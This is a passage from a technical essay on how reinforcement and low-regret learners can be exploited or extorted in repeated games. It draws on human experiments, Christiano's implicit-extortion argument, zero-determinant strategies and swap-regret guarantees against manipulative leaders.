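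People had the same problem. Among 64 participants who played each other, only 15% of those in the second role beat their opponent. They chose the tempting action 48% of the time in the first 100 rounds and 45% in the next 100. Fewer than a tenth of all participants behaved most like a simple reward learner, so the experiment is better evidence about the role than about plain learning. Even the more sophisticated players in the second role mainly reduced their opponent's lead and did not earn significantly more themselves.

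In another experiment, 76 people played against computers that used either fictitious play or the influence model. People in the first role earned more against fictitious play, but the computer's model made no difference to earnings in the second role.

### People against learning algorithms

In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) had people play against two learning algorithms that relied more directly on rewards. The *reinforcement* algorithm keeps a running score for each action and chooses actions in proportion to their scores. *Experience-weighted attraction* also gives some credit to actions it did not take, based on what they would have earned. Shachat and Swarthout fitted both algorithms to earlier human play.

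Participants began by playing another person. After 23 rounds, the experimenters secretly replaced each person's opponent with an algorithm, which had been updating its scores from the start. There were two games:

- In Pursue-Evade, the evader pays the pursuer 1 if both choose Left, 2 if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. By choosing Left two thirds of the time, the evader can hold its average loss to 0.67.
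- In Gamble-Safe, the safe action always pays 1, while the gamble pays 2 or 0 depending on the other player's move.

The algorithms were good at detecting when a person favoured one action. In four of the six combinations of game, role and algorithm, their choices shifted clearly towards the best reply, and in one combination the correlation with the person's choices was −0.98. People shifted less systematically. But the algorithms' shifts were too small to benefit them. One person in Gamble-Safe chose the safe action in every round, so the algorithm could have earned 2 each time by gambling, but it gambled only about 70% of the time.

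None of the six combinations earned significantly more than people did in the same role, and two earned significantly less. Five of the six also averaged less than the role could guarantee, although some gaps were small. The reinforcement algorithm averaged 0.898 in one role of Gamble-Safe, where playing safe would have earned it 1. As the evader in Pursue-Evade, experience-weighted attraction lost 0.72 per round, 0.05 more than necessary.

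Shachat and Swarthout trace the two clear losses mainly to how the algorithms choose, rather than to people outwitting them. When two actions have earned about the same, experience-weighted attraction picks each about half the time. An evader has to pick Left two thirds of the time to be safe, but the algorithm doesn't favor Left when the scores are equal.

Choosing more decisively brings a different danger, because it can make a learner predictable. Shachat and Swarthout review earlier experiments in which people comfortably beat fictitious play, which usually plays its best reply and is therefore easy to predict. In one experiment, from 1967, people did even better against a version that used only the last five rounds.

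### How the outcomes score on the four measures

The first three rows below use the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and assume that exploration has faded. The last row uses the average result for experience-weighted attraction as the evader.

| Opponent and outcome | Own payoff vs security level | Regret per round | Other's payoff vs its Stackelberg value | Own share of joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect, or a copy that defects | 1 vs 1 | 0 | 1 vs 1 | No joint gain |
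| Tit-for-tat, or a copy, with steady cooperation | 3 vs 1 | 2 | 3 vs 1 | 1/2 |
| Identical learner, unequal example | 1.42 vs 1 | 0.78 | 2.92 vs 1 | 0.18 |
| A person in Pursue-Evade | −0.72 vs −0.67 | At least 0.05 | 0.72 vs 0.67 | No joint gain |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a plain learner reaches its security level against all of these opponents, but it satisfies the regret and Stackelberg measures only when both players end up defecting. In games where guaranteeing the security level requires randomising in the right proportions, it can fall below that level against people.

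Steady cooperation and the unequal arrangement fail the same two measures, so they differ only in how the joint gain is shared, which a plain learner does not track. The exploited learner in the unequal example earns more than its security level and could not gain by changing its strategy, so it has no reward incentive to resist. That arrangement arose by accident, but an extortionate opponent can aim for it deliberately.

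## Why learners give in to extortion

Some opponents exploit a learner on purpose, like the one behind the cyberattacks in Christiano's 2018 essay *implicit extortion*. Such a manipulator could also demand a leak of information or a purchase, and could punish refusals by spreading rumours. The argument that a learner will give in has three premises:

1. A learner repeats whatever has brought it more reward.
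2. Against a manipulator that punishes every refusal, paying brings more reward than refusing.
3. Being known to pay has a cost, but the cost arrives too late for the learner to connect it with paying.

If all three hold, the learner comes to pay and cannot learn to stop.

### How far the premises hold

Reinforcement learning is, roughly, repeating what has been rewarded, and adding the ability to plan does not help much against extortion. A *model-based* learner learns to predict the consequences of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. As Christiano points out, it would learn that refusing leads to something bad, and would plan to give in. It could stop trusting patterns it cannot explain, but this would be a serious handicap, because an agent can discover many causes only by experiment. Organisations have the same weakness. If a manipulator starts a smear campaign every time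 a company changes its product, the company may conclude that its customers dislike change.

Paying beats refusing only if the manipulator is committed to attacking. Attacks cost it money, so it might give up for good after ten refusals in a row. With demands of 100 dollars and attacks that do 150 dollars of damage, those ten refusals would cost the learner 500 dollars more than paying. It would recover that within five days once the attacks and demands stopped. But a learner that usually pays and explores with ε = 0.1 has a one in ten billion chance of refusing ten times in a row, so it would almost certainly never discover that the manipulator would give up.

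The timing of the reputational cost matters most. Suppose a second extortionist demands 100 dollars only on the day after each payment to the first. With γ = 0.9, paying the first now costs 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190 dollars, while refusing costs 150. A Q-learner that remembers the previous day could learn to refuse. The argument therefore applies to reputations that build up slowly, and a learner may escape when the consequences of paying come quickly.

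A better theory of rational choice does not remove the problem either. According to Christiano, an agent following causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes, should pay an extortionist who is already committed, even though a policy of paying is a bad mistake. An agent following updateless decision theory, which chooses among whole policies, typically refuses because a willingness to pay attracts extortion. However, an agent can apply this reasoning only if it recognises the extortion, and an unexplained run of bad luck after each refusal may not look like extortion.

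One reader of the essay objected that practising this kind of extortion seems to take about as much foresight as avoiding it, and asked who would do the extorting if learners cannot look that far ahead. Christiano answered that it could be other kinds of agent, including people, AI systems trained to imitate people, and learners whose reward functions encourage extortion. Once the rule is in place, the manipulator needs no foresight, because a simple script could launch an attack after each missed payment.

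### What extortion costs the manipulator

In Christiano's example, each attack costs the manipulator 500 dollars, more than three times the damage it does, but the extortion is still profitable. A learner that has settled on paying refuses only when it explores, which is one demand in ten with ε = 0.1. Over ten demands, the manipulator collects 900 dollars and spends 500 on one attack, for a profit of 400 dollars.

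More generally, let b be the manipulator's benefit from each payment and k its cost for each attack. Its average profit per demand is

(1 − ε)b − εk

which is positive when

b/k > ε/(1 − ε)

Here b/k is 100/500 = 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The manipulator could spend up to 900 dollars on each attack before losing money. If the learner explored only 1% of the time, the manipulator could spend up to 9,900 dollars.

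Christiano's approximate version of this condition is that "payment efficiency" times "destructive efficiency" must exceed ε. Payment efficiency is the manipulator's benefit from a payment divided by the target's cost of making it. Destructive efficiency is the damage to the target divided by the manipulator's cost of causing it. In the example these are 100/100 = 1 and 150/500 = 0.3, so their product is 0.3, which exceeds the ε of 0.1.

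The two versions can disagree. If each attack cost 1,200 dollars, the product would be 0.125, which still passes the approximate test, but the manipulator would spend 1,200 dollars to collect 900. The approximate version works best when the manipulator can shrink its attacks until they do barely more damage than a payment. At the same efficiency, an attack that does 101 dollars of damage would cost 808 dollars, leaving a profit of 92. But the learner would then gain only 1 dollar from paying instead of 50, so a policy gradient learner would learn to pay about fifty times more slowly.

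The usual remedy for losses against always-defect is to reduce exploration over time, but this makes extortion more profitable for the manipulator because the learner refuses less often. If the learner in the original example refused one time in six, the manipulator would only break even. The learner would lose about 108 dollars a day on average, compared with 105 if it refused one time in ten. Losing the extra 3 dollars a day would be worthwhile if it persuaded the manipulator to leave. But each extra refusal costs the learner 50 dollars at the time, so the learner has no immediate incentive to refuse more often.

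### Starting with rewards

All of this assumes the learner already gives in. Until it does, the manipulator has to punish many refusals, which Christiano accepts may be a major hurdle.

How much the manipulator must spend depends on the learner. One example is a single-state Q-learner that counts only the current day's reward, does not explore, and starts with both estimates at 0. With α = 0.1, it settles on paying after 11 attacks and 36 payments. By then the manipulator has spent 5,500 dollars and collected 3,600, and it recovers the difference with 19 more payments. A policy gradient learner that starts with a 1% chance of paying is much more expensive to extort. With α = 0.01 and the average reward as its baseline, it is attacked more than 200 times before that chance reaches 50%. By then the manipulator has spent over 100,000 dollars and received about a dozen payments.

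The manipulator can avoid most of this expense by rewarding compliance first. In Christiano's version, it sends the target 20 dollars for every 10 it receives. Once the target pays consistently, the manipulator gradually reduces the reward and increases the punishment for refusing. The same plan for demands of 100 dollars might look like this:

| Stage | Learner's reward for paying | Learner's reward for refusing | Advantage of paying | Manipulator's gain per payment |
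|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send back 150, no attacks | +50 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Send back 75, attacks do 75 of damage | −25 | −75 | 50 | 25 |
| Send back nothing, attacks do 150 of damage | −100 | −150 | 50 | 100 |

The learner is 50 dollars better off paying at every stage, so the average push towards paying stays the same. Rewards cost the manipulator money only when the learner pays, while attacks cost it money only when the learner refuses. The manipulator therefore spends least by using rewards while payments are rare and attacks once refusals are rare. The stubborn policy gradient learner makes only a dozen or so payments before it reaches a 50% chance of paying, so getting it there with rewards would cost the manipulator about 600 dollars, compared with more than 100,000 dollars with attacks.

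A sudden switch to the last stage would backfire for a while, at least with the Q-learner. If its estimates are +50 for paying and 0 for refusing, four payments that bring nothing back lower its estimate for paying below 0. It then starts refusing, and the manipulator has to attack. A gradual change gives exploratory refusals time to lower the estimate for refusing too.

### Exploitation through incentive payments

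Simulated agents can end up in a similar position after receiving payments that later stop. *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) studies a two-player game in which one player must pull a lever before the other can leave through a door. Pulling the lever costs 1 and leaving earns 1.1. Two agents that learned independently both stayed put and earned 0.

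Chelărescu then let the agents pay each other out of their own rewards using Learning to Incentivize Others. This method lets an agent work out how a payment will change what the recipient learns, so the paying agent is more than a plain learner. One agent ended up collecting the whole reward at the door, while the other kept pulling the lever even after the payments stopped and earned less than the 0 it could have had by staying put. Chelărescu measures exploitation as this shortfall, which is what an agent would have earned by learning independently minus what it earned with payments, or zero if the payments left it no worse off.

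Letting agents reject payments prevented the exploitation but also ended the cooperation, and both agents went back to staying put. The payoffs help to explain why, since only payments between 1 and 1.1 leave neither agent worse off. The agent at the lever needs at least 1 to cover its cost, and the agent at the door loses out if it pays more than 1.1.

The measure also depends on what independent learners do. In the original version of the game, where leaving earns 10, both independent learners rushed to the door and lost 1 each. An unpaid agent that pulled the lever would also lose 1, so the measure would not count it as exploited.

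An agent that controls another agent's rewards can still end up worse off. In a more complicated game, one agent cleans a river so that the other can harvest apples, and the harvester pays the cleaner. The cleaner earned about 100 and the harvester lost about 60, although each would have earned about 5 independently. When the harvester tried to pay less, the cleaner stopped cooperating.

### Extortion in the prisoner's dilemma

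A player can also extort by withholding cooperation, with no attacks or payments. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a memory-one player can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Such a strategy is a *zero-determinant strategy*, a name that comes from a determinant in their proof. The extortionate kind forces

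s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1)

where s_X and s_Y are the average payoffs of the extortioner and its opponent, and 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. The *extortion factor* χ is greater than 1. With χ = 3, whatever the opponent gains over mutual defection, the extortioner gains three times as much.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give a proof that needs no determinants in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. The first letter of each outcome is the extortioner's move, so CD means it cooperated and its opponent defected, and p_CD is its probability of cooperating after that outcome. The proof tracks how the extortioner's chance of cooperating changes from one round to the next. After CD, the chance goes from 1 to p_CD, a change of p_CD − 1. After DC, it goes from 0 to p_DC.

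Over a long game, these changes must average out to zero, because a probability cannot keep rising or falling forever. If v_CC, v_CD, v_DC and v_DD are the shares of rounds with each outcome, then

(p_CC − 1)v_CC + (p_CD − 1)v_CD + p_DC v_DC + p_DD v_DD = 0

Now let x and y be the extortioner's and the opponent's payoffs for an outcome. The extortioner picks its probabilities so that the number multiplying each share equals

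φ[(x − 1) − χ(y − 1)]

where φ is a positive number small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1. The left side of the equation then adds up to φ[(s_X − 1) − χ(s_Y − 1)]. Since this has to be zero, s_X − 1 = χ(s_Y − 1).

With χ = 3 and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, φ can be at most 1/13. Press and Dyson take half of that, 1/26:

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | x − 1 | y − 1 | (x − 1) − 3(y − 1) | Divided by 26 | Extortioner cooperates with probability |
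|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2/13 | 1 − 2/13 = 11/13 |
| C, D | −1 | 4 | −13 | −1/2 | 1 − 1/2 = 1/2 |
| D, C | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strategy looks fairly friendly because it cooperates about 85% of the time after mutual cooperation and forgives half of its opponent's defections. It gains its advantage by occasionally defecting unprovoked and then rarely returning to cooperation.

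If the opponent always cooperates, the extortioner defects with probability 2/13 after a round of mutual cooperation and returns to cooperating with probability 7/26 after a round in which it defected. In the long run, both players cooperate in 7/11 of rounds, and only the extortioner defects in the other 4/11. The opponent earns 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91 per round, while the extortioner earns 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73. Compared with mutual defection, the opponent gains 10/11 per round and the extortioner gains 30/11.

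The proof holds however the opponent chooses its moves. Press and Dyson also prove that the opponent cannot break the relation with a longer memory or by changing strategy every round. The opponent controls only how far both payoffs rise above 1.

By the four measures used earlier, the fully cooperative opponent earns more than its security level of 1 but gets only a quarter of the joint gain. Its regret is 1.64 per round, and the extortioner earns 3.73, compared with its Stackelberg value of 1. Whether this is extortion in the same sense as the cyberattack depends on the default outcome. If the default is mutual defection, the opponent gains and the extortioner is only bargaining hard, but the opponent loses 1.09 per round if the default is mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game.

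### Why a learner climbs towards full cooperation

Against the factor-3 strategy, an opponent that ignores the past and cooperates at a fixed rate earns the following on average:

| Opponent's rate of cooperation | Opponent's payoff | Extortioner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| 100% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Each increase in cooperation raises the learner's own payoff, so a learner that follows its long-run payoff keeps cooperating more until it always cooperates. The extortioner's payoff rises three times as fast, but a plain learner responds only to its own payoff. It could reduce the extortioner's payoff only by reducing its own.

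A learner that counts only the current round learns to defect instead, as it does against tit-for-tat, and both players end up with 1. Being short-sighted protects it here, but the same learner would pay the cyberattacker, because that punishment comes on the same day.

The extortioner also cannot demand too much, because a larger extortion factor χ weakens the learner's incentive to cooperate. A fully cooperative opponent earns (12 + 3χ)/(2 + 3χ), which is 1.91 for a factor of 3, 1.31 for a factor of 10, and close to 1 for very large factors. If the learner starts by always defecting, its payoff initially rises at a rate of 15/(1 + 4χ) as it raises its chance of cooperating after mutual defection, or about 1.15 for a factor of 3 and 0.37 for a factor of 10. A learner that has to estimate this slope from noisy experience could easily miss the smaller one.

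A positive slope at the start does not guarantee that the learner reaches the highest available payoff. It might get stuck at a *local optimum*, where every small change lowers its payoff even though a better strategy exists. Press and Dyson tested this numerically with a factor of 5, letting the learner take small steps that raised its payoff. Every run reached the highest available payoff, but they had no proof that this always happens.

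Let T be the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, S the cooperator's payoff in that case, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection. Chen and Zinger later showed that if S + T lies between 2P and 2R, every path along which the learner's payoff keeps rising ends in repeated cooperation. This holds against every zero-determinant strategy that makes the two players' payoffs rise together, including the extortionate ones. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) summarises the result. The payoffs used here meet the condition, since S + T is 5, which lies between 2 and 6.

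Outside that range, learners sometimes get stuck in mutual defection. Mirani and McAvoy raised the payoff for mutual defection to 3 and the payoff for mutual cooperation to 4, which puts S + T below 2P. They then tested 100 zero-determinant strategies, each against learners with 100 random starting points. Every strategy left some learners in permanent mutual defection, about 15% on average.

Extortion also works reliably only if the opponent uses an exact zero-determinant strategy. With the standard payoffs, Mirani and McAvoy found a memory-one strategy outside that family against which a learner could earn 2.57 by cooperating, while its opponent earned 3.29. About 61% of learners settled on defecting instead and earned 1.06. Learners did better on the whole when they tried random changes to their strategy instead of adjusting it smoothly toward higher payoffs, but making those random changes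 larger lowered their average payoff about 16% of the time.

The main result still holds with discounting if the players are patient enough. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) extends the proof to discounted payoffs. With the payoffs used here, the paper's result applies when the discount factor γ is above 1/2. In one of the paper's other games, a run with γ = 0.99 finished after 247 steps, while one with γ = 0.34, just above the minimum for that game, took 9,841.

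The extortioner has to adjust its strategy for discounting. With γ = 0.9, it can keep the factor of 3 by defecting in the first round and dividing each of its four cooperation probabilities by 0.9. The first three become about 94%, 56% and 30%, and the last stays at zero. Full cooperation still earns the learner a discounted average of 21/11 per round. The extortioner can enforce a factor of 3 only when γ is at least 9/13, or about 0.69.

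All these proofs cover learners that always know which small changes would raise their payoffs. A Q-learner has only samples, but if it remembers the last round, an opponent with a fixed memory-one strategy is a stationary environment, which another learner is not. The standard convergence proof therefore applies. With enough exploration and a suitably shrinking learning rate, the Q-learner finds its best reply, which is to cooperate, so the extortion succeeds.

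People seem less compliant than reinforcement learners. *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (2015) describes a striking lack of cooperation by human players against extortion strategies, even though full cooperation would earn them the most.

### When the extortioner adapts too

So far the extortioner has kept to one strategy. Press and Dyson note that a player facing an opponent without a theory of mind can leave its strategy running unattended. An opponent that understands the situation might refuse to cooperate, hoping that the extortioner will lower its extortion factor, but this won't work if the extortioner isn't watching.

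Success makes it harder for an extortioner to stay committed to its strategy. Against a learner that now always cooperates, it earns 3.73 per round but could earn 5 by always defecting. If it switches, the learner soon finds that defecting earns more, and both fall back to 1. An extortioner that learns from its own rewards could therefore destroy the arrangement that benefits it. Other opponents can also exploit an extortioner that adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, describe fixed "unbending" strategies that push such an extortioner towards fairness. Meulemans and colleagues obtained their extortioners by training agents against naive learners, which adapted in a simpler way.

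Extortioners also do badly against each other. If both use a factor of 3, each player's gain over mutual defection must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. In simulations of a single evolving population, Hilbe and colleagues found that this limits how far extortion spreads, because extortioners meet more often as they become more common. Selection favoured them only in very small populations, where beating one's immediate rivals matters more than earning a high payoff.

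Christiano explains that agents rarely extort evolution because they would have to keep up their punishments for many generations of the target, and few agents act over such long periods. Evolution might otherwise be an easy target, since natural selection repeats whatever has worked and has no foresight.

Humans do have that advantage over bacteria. He sees something like implicit extortion in medicine: when some bacteria become resistant to one antibiotic, doctors take extra trouble to wipe them out with a second, even though they could not do this if resistance were widespread. This makes resistance to the first antibiotic less rewarding for the bacteria.

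Hilbe and colleagues tested the effect of such a gap in speed by simulating the prisoner's dilemma between two separate populations, hosts and the symbionts living inside them, so extortionate hosts never had to play each other. When both populations evolved at the same speed, neither managed to extort the other. When the symbionts evolved faster, they did better at first because they adjusted quickly to their hosts. But in the long run the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90% of the joint gain on average. The hosts gained this advantage because they changed more slowly, not because they had more foresight than the symbionts.

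## What low-regret learning guarantees and what it leaves open

The learners that gave in to extortion followed rules that don't guarantee any level of performance. Other rules guarantee low regret against every opponent, which means that over a long game the learner does almost as well as it would have done by always playing its best single action. This guarantee prevents some kinds of exploitation, but in the prisoner's dilemma it also prevents cooperation.

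### Exponential weights

The standard low-regret rule is *exponential weights*, also called multiplicative weights or Hedge. It keeps a running total for each action, which is what that action would have earned if the learner had played it in every round so far. Each action then gets a weight:

weight = (1 + η)^(total / h)

Here h is the size of the payoff range and η is a learning rate. The learner picks each action with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose η = 1 and the other player cooperates in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma. Defecting would have earned 5 and cooperating 3, so their weights are 2 and about 1.52. The learner therefore defects in the second round with probability 57%.

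Long games call for a much smaller η. With K actions and n rounds, Hartline proves that setting η to √(ln K / n) keeps average regret per round at or below 2h√(ln K / n). In the prisoner's dilemma, this limit is 0.083 after 10,000 rounds and 0.0083 after a million. The randomness is essential because an opponent that can predict every move of a rule without it can make sure the rule earns nothing, using the same trick that defeats follow the leader.

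Exponential weights requires the rewards that the other actions would have earned, but a plain learner receives only its own reward. A variant called Exp3 estimates the missing rewards. It divides each reward by the probability with which it chose that action, and records 0 for the actions it did not choose. These estimates are right on average because the division gives more weight to rewards from rarely chosen actions. A plain learner can therefore have the guarantee, but it learns more slowly, and the limit on regret after 10,000 rounds rises from 0.083 to about 0.15.

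### Low regret in the prisoner's dilemma

If the other player's move stays fixed, cooperating costs the learner 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Compared with always defecting, the learner's total regret is therefore

2 × (rounds of mutual cooperation) + 1 × (rounds in which only the learner cooperated)

The learner's total regret is at least as large as the number of times it cooperated. Exponential weights has a total regret of at most 833 units over 10,000 rounds, so on average it cooperates in at most 8.3% of them. Against always-defect, it cooperates only about 420 times.

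An extortioner gets very little from a low-regret learner. Against the zero-determinant strategy with an extortion factor of 3, play settles close to mutual defection and both players earn about 1. But the learner could have earned 1.91 by always cooperating. It also defects against tit-for-tat, earning about 1 when it could have earned 3. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that when both players have low regret, mutual defection is the only possible long-run outcome.

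The same guarantee makes a learner pay the cyberattacker, whose punishment comes on the same day, because every refusal adds 50 dollars of regret.

### Counting the other player's reactions

Policy regret, which Crandall calls disappointment, accounts for the other player's reactions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) measures it against the best fixed action. Over 10,000 rounds against tit-for-tat, always cooperating earns 30,000 and always defecting earns 10,004. A learner with low policy regret therefore has to cooperate most of the time.

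A low-regret rule can achieve this by making decisions less often. The learner divides the game into blocks, repeats one action throughout each block, and treats the block's average payoff as a single reward. If the blocks are much longer than the other player's memory, most of each average reflects how the other player responds to that action. With blocks of 100 rounds, the averages are:

| Other player | Learner cooperates for a block | Learner defects for a block |
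|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.97 to 3.00 | 1.00 to 1.04 |
| Extortioner with a factor of 3 | 1.86 to 1.91 | 1.00 to 1.05 |

Each range covers both possibilities for what the learner did in the previous block. The extortioner's move also depends on its own last move, so an old move can affect play indefinitely, but its influence shrinks by at least 42% per round and is negligible after ten rounds.

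Playing in blocks leads the learner to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but also to give in to the extortioner, because in both cases its only feedback is that cooperative blocks earn higher rewards. Playing in blocks is only a setting, so the learner still has no added mechanism.

Policy regret per round falls more slowly than ordinary regret per round. Ignoring constant factors, total regret after 10,000 rounds is about 460 units for the block method and 100 for an ordinary low-regret rule. Crandall proved that no learner can keep policy regret low against every opponent. For example, an opponent with unlimited memory may punish a wrong first move forever.

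The two kinds of regret can conflict. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, construct a game in which a player earns 0 if their previous two moves differed. If those moves matched, the player earns a half for repeating the action and 1 for switching. Repeating one action forever is the best plan and earns a half per round, but its ordinary regret is also a half per round, because switching would have paid 1 every time. Any learner with low ordinary regret must earn almost nothing in this game.

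Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when both players use slow-reacting low-regret rules such as exponential weights. Both players then have low policy regret too. But two such learners still end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Their policy regret stays low because the calculation changes only a limited number of recent moves, and a slow learner would hardly respond to so short a spell of cooperation.

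Liu and colleagues measure regret against a wider set of alternatives, including strategies that respond to the history of play. By their measure, two tit-for-tat players have low regret, although their ordinary regret grows in every round. The methods for reducing this new kind of regret need extra assumptions, such as limits on memory or an opponent that changes its strategy slowly. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, where hunting together gives the highest reward but hunting alone fails, learners that minimised the new kinds of regret could reach more cooperative outcomes.

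### Manipulating a learner that relies on totals

Low-regret learners have another weakness that does not appear in the prisoner's dilemma, because showing it takes three actions. Exponential weights and common versions of Exp3 are *mean-based* learners, which rarely play an action once its total payoff has fallen well behind the best total. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) builds a mean-based version of the standard rule that usually takes the action that looks best and sometimes explores.

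Deng and colleagues designed the following game to exploit this habit. The leader chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, and the 0.1 stands for any small bonus.

| Leader's move | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, but it cannot achieve this by commitment. If it commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the leader gets −2. If it commits to playing Up at least half the time, the leader gets 0 when the learner replies with Left and at most 0 when the learner replies with Right. The leader's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

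The leader can instead play Up for half the game and Down for the other half against a mean-based learner. The table shows a 10,000-round game against a learner that always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Totals at the end (Left, Middle, Right) | Leader earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5,000 | Up | Left | 500, −5,000, 0 | 0 | 500 |
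| 5,001 to 5,500 | Down | Left | 0, −4,500, 0 | 0 | −500 |
| 5,501 to 10,000 | Down | Right | −4,500, 0, 0 | 9,000 | 0 |

After the switch to Down, Middle is the learner's best reply in every round. But Middle's total payoff is 5,000 units behind after the first half, and it only catches up as the game ends. The leader earns 0.9 per round, and this approaches 1 as the bonus gets smaller. An actual exponential-weights learner shifts between actions gradually and still plays Right quite often during the first half, and the leader loses 2 each time. Over 10,000 rounds the leader therefore averages about 0.6, and this gets closer to 0.9 in longer games.

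The learner earns exactly 0 over the whole game, which is its security level, since Right always gives it 0. It also has no regret, because always playing Middle or Right would have earned 0 too. If the leader had committed to a strategy worth 0 to itself, the learner would have earned between 0 and 0.1 per round. So the leader gains a lot by manipulating the learner, while the learner loses at most 0.1 per round compared with an honest commitment. The damage is greater in the auction that Braverman and colleagues designed, where the seller takes everything the buyer stood to gain.

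A Q-learner with a fixed learning rate gradually forgets old payoffs, so it is not mean-based. But it has a related problem because an action it has stopped choosing keeps its old estimate until exploration corrects it. For example, after the leader has played Up for a long time, a single-state Q-learner that counts only the current payoff, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, has an estimate for Middle close to −1. When the leader switches to Down, the learner soon moves to Right, and it has to try Middle seven times before that estimate rises above 0. This takes around 140 rounds, in which the leader averages about 1.7.

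The leader's profit depends on when the game ends. If the game stops after 5,000 rounds, the leader has earned nothing, and if the leader keeps playing Down after round 10,000, the learner switches to Middle and the leader loses 2 per round. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies an employer that pays a learning worker. It finds that even mild uncertainty about when the relationship will end sharply reduces what the employer can gain by changing the contract over time.

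The leader also has to find a good plan. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026), no efficient method can find a nearly optimal plan against mean-based learners in every game unless P = NP, even if the leader knows the learner's exact rule and can randomise. This is a worst-case result, so it offers little protection in a game where the leader can exploit the learner by playing Up and then Down.

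### Swap regret

The manipulated learner has no ordinary regret because Middle's losses in the first half cancel its gains in the second. *Swap regret* separates the two halves. It allows a different replacement for each action the learner used:

swap regret = max over π [ Σ u(π(aₜ), bₜ) ] − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here π is a rule such as "play Middle wherever you played Right, and change nothing else". In the example, this rule would have earned the learner 1 instead of 0 in each of the last 4,500 rounds. The learner's swap regret is therefore 4,500 units, or 0.45 per round.

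Hartline describes how to build a learner with low swap regret from copies of exponential weights, one for each action. In every round, each copy outputs a probability for each action. The learner chooses its own probabilities so that picking a copy with those probabilities, then drawing an action from that copy's output, gives the same probabilities over actions. Each copy then updates on the round's payoffs, scaled by the probability that the learner gave that copy's action.

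The copy for Right therefore learns mostly from rounds in which the learner was likely to play Right. In the manipulation game, most of these rounds come after the leader switches to Down, when Middle gives the learner a payoff of 1. Because this copy has counted little of Middle's earlier losses, it starts recommending Middle almost at once, and the leader's plan fails.

The extra protection comes with a somewhat looser bound on regret. With three actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, the upper bound after 10,000 rounds is about 0.073 per round for swap regret, compared with 0.042 for ordinary regret with exponential weights.

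Low swap regret also stops every other manipulation of this kind. Deng and colleagues prove that the leader can earn no more than its Stackelberg value per round in the long run. The idea is to sort the rounds by what the learner played:

1. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the leader used some mixture of Up and Down.
2. Low swap regret means that Right was close to a best reply to that mixture, or else replacing it would have earned the learner noticeably more.
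3. The leader could therefore have earned about the same by committing to that mixture. No commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value, so the leader cannot have averaged much more than that in these rounds.
4. The same argument covers Left and Middle, and therefore the whole game.

Because the guarantee is only approximate, the leader can still gain something extra. Hartline shows that this extra gain per round is at most a constant times the learner's swap regret per round, where the constant depends on the game. In the manipulation game the constant is 2. If the learner tolerates a loss of r per round from playing Right, the leader can play Down a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the time and earn 2r. This matches the example, where the learner's swap regret was 0.45 and the leader earned 0.9. With a swap regret of 0.073, the leader could earn at most about 0.15.

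In games with only two actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, any low-regret learner also has low swap regret. Apart from leaving every action unchanged, there are only three rules for replacing the learner's actions: always play the first, always play the second, or exchange the two. The gain from exchanging them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules. Low regret means that neither of those gains is large, so their sum is not large either.

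Protecting a learner from exploitation in every game requires low swap regret. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove that if a learning rule can suffer a total swap regret of R, there is a game in which the leader earns R/2 more than its Stackelberg value allows. The game they construct may look artificial, since the leader has 2^N actions when the learner has N.

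### Where the protection runs out

The guarantee can take millions of rounds to become useful. In Hartline's example with the tiny mistakes, suppose each mistake lowers the learner's payoff by 0.001 and gives the leader 1. The constant is then 1,000, so a swap regret of 0.001 per round could still give the leader 1 per round. A learner tuned for payoffs between 0 and 1 needs about 5.5 million rounds before its guarantee limits swap regret to even 0.001 per round.

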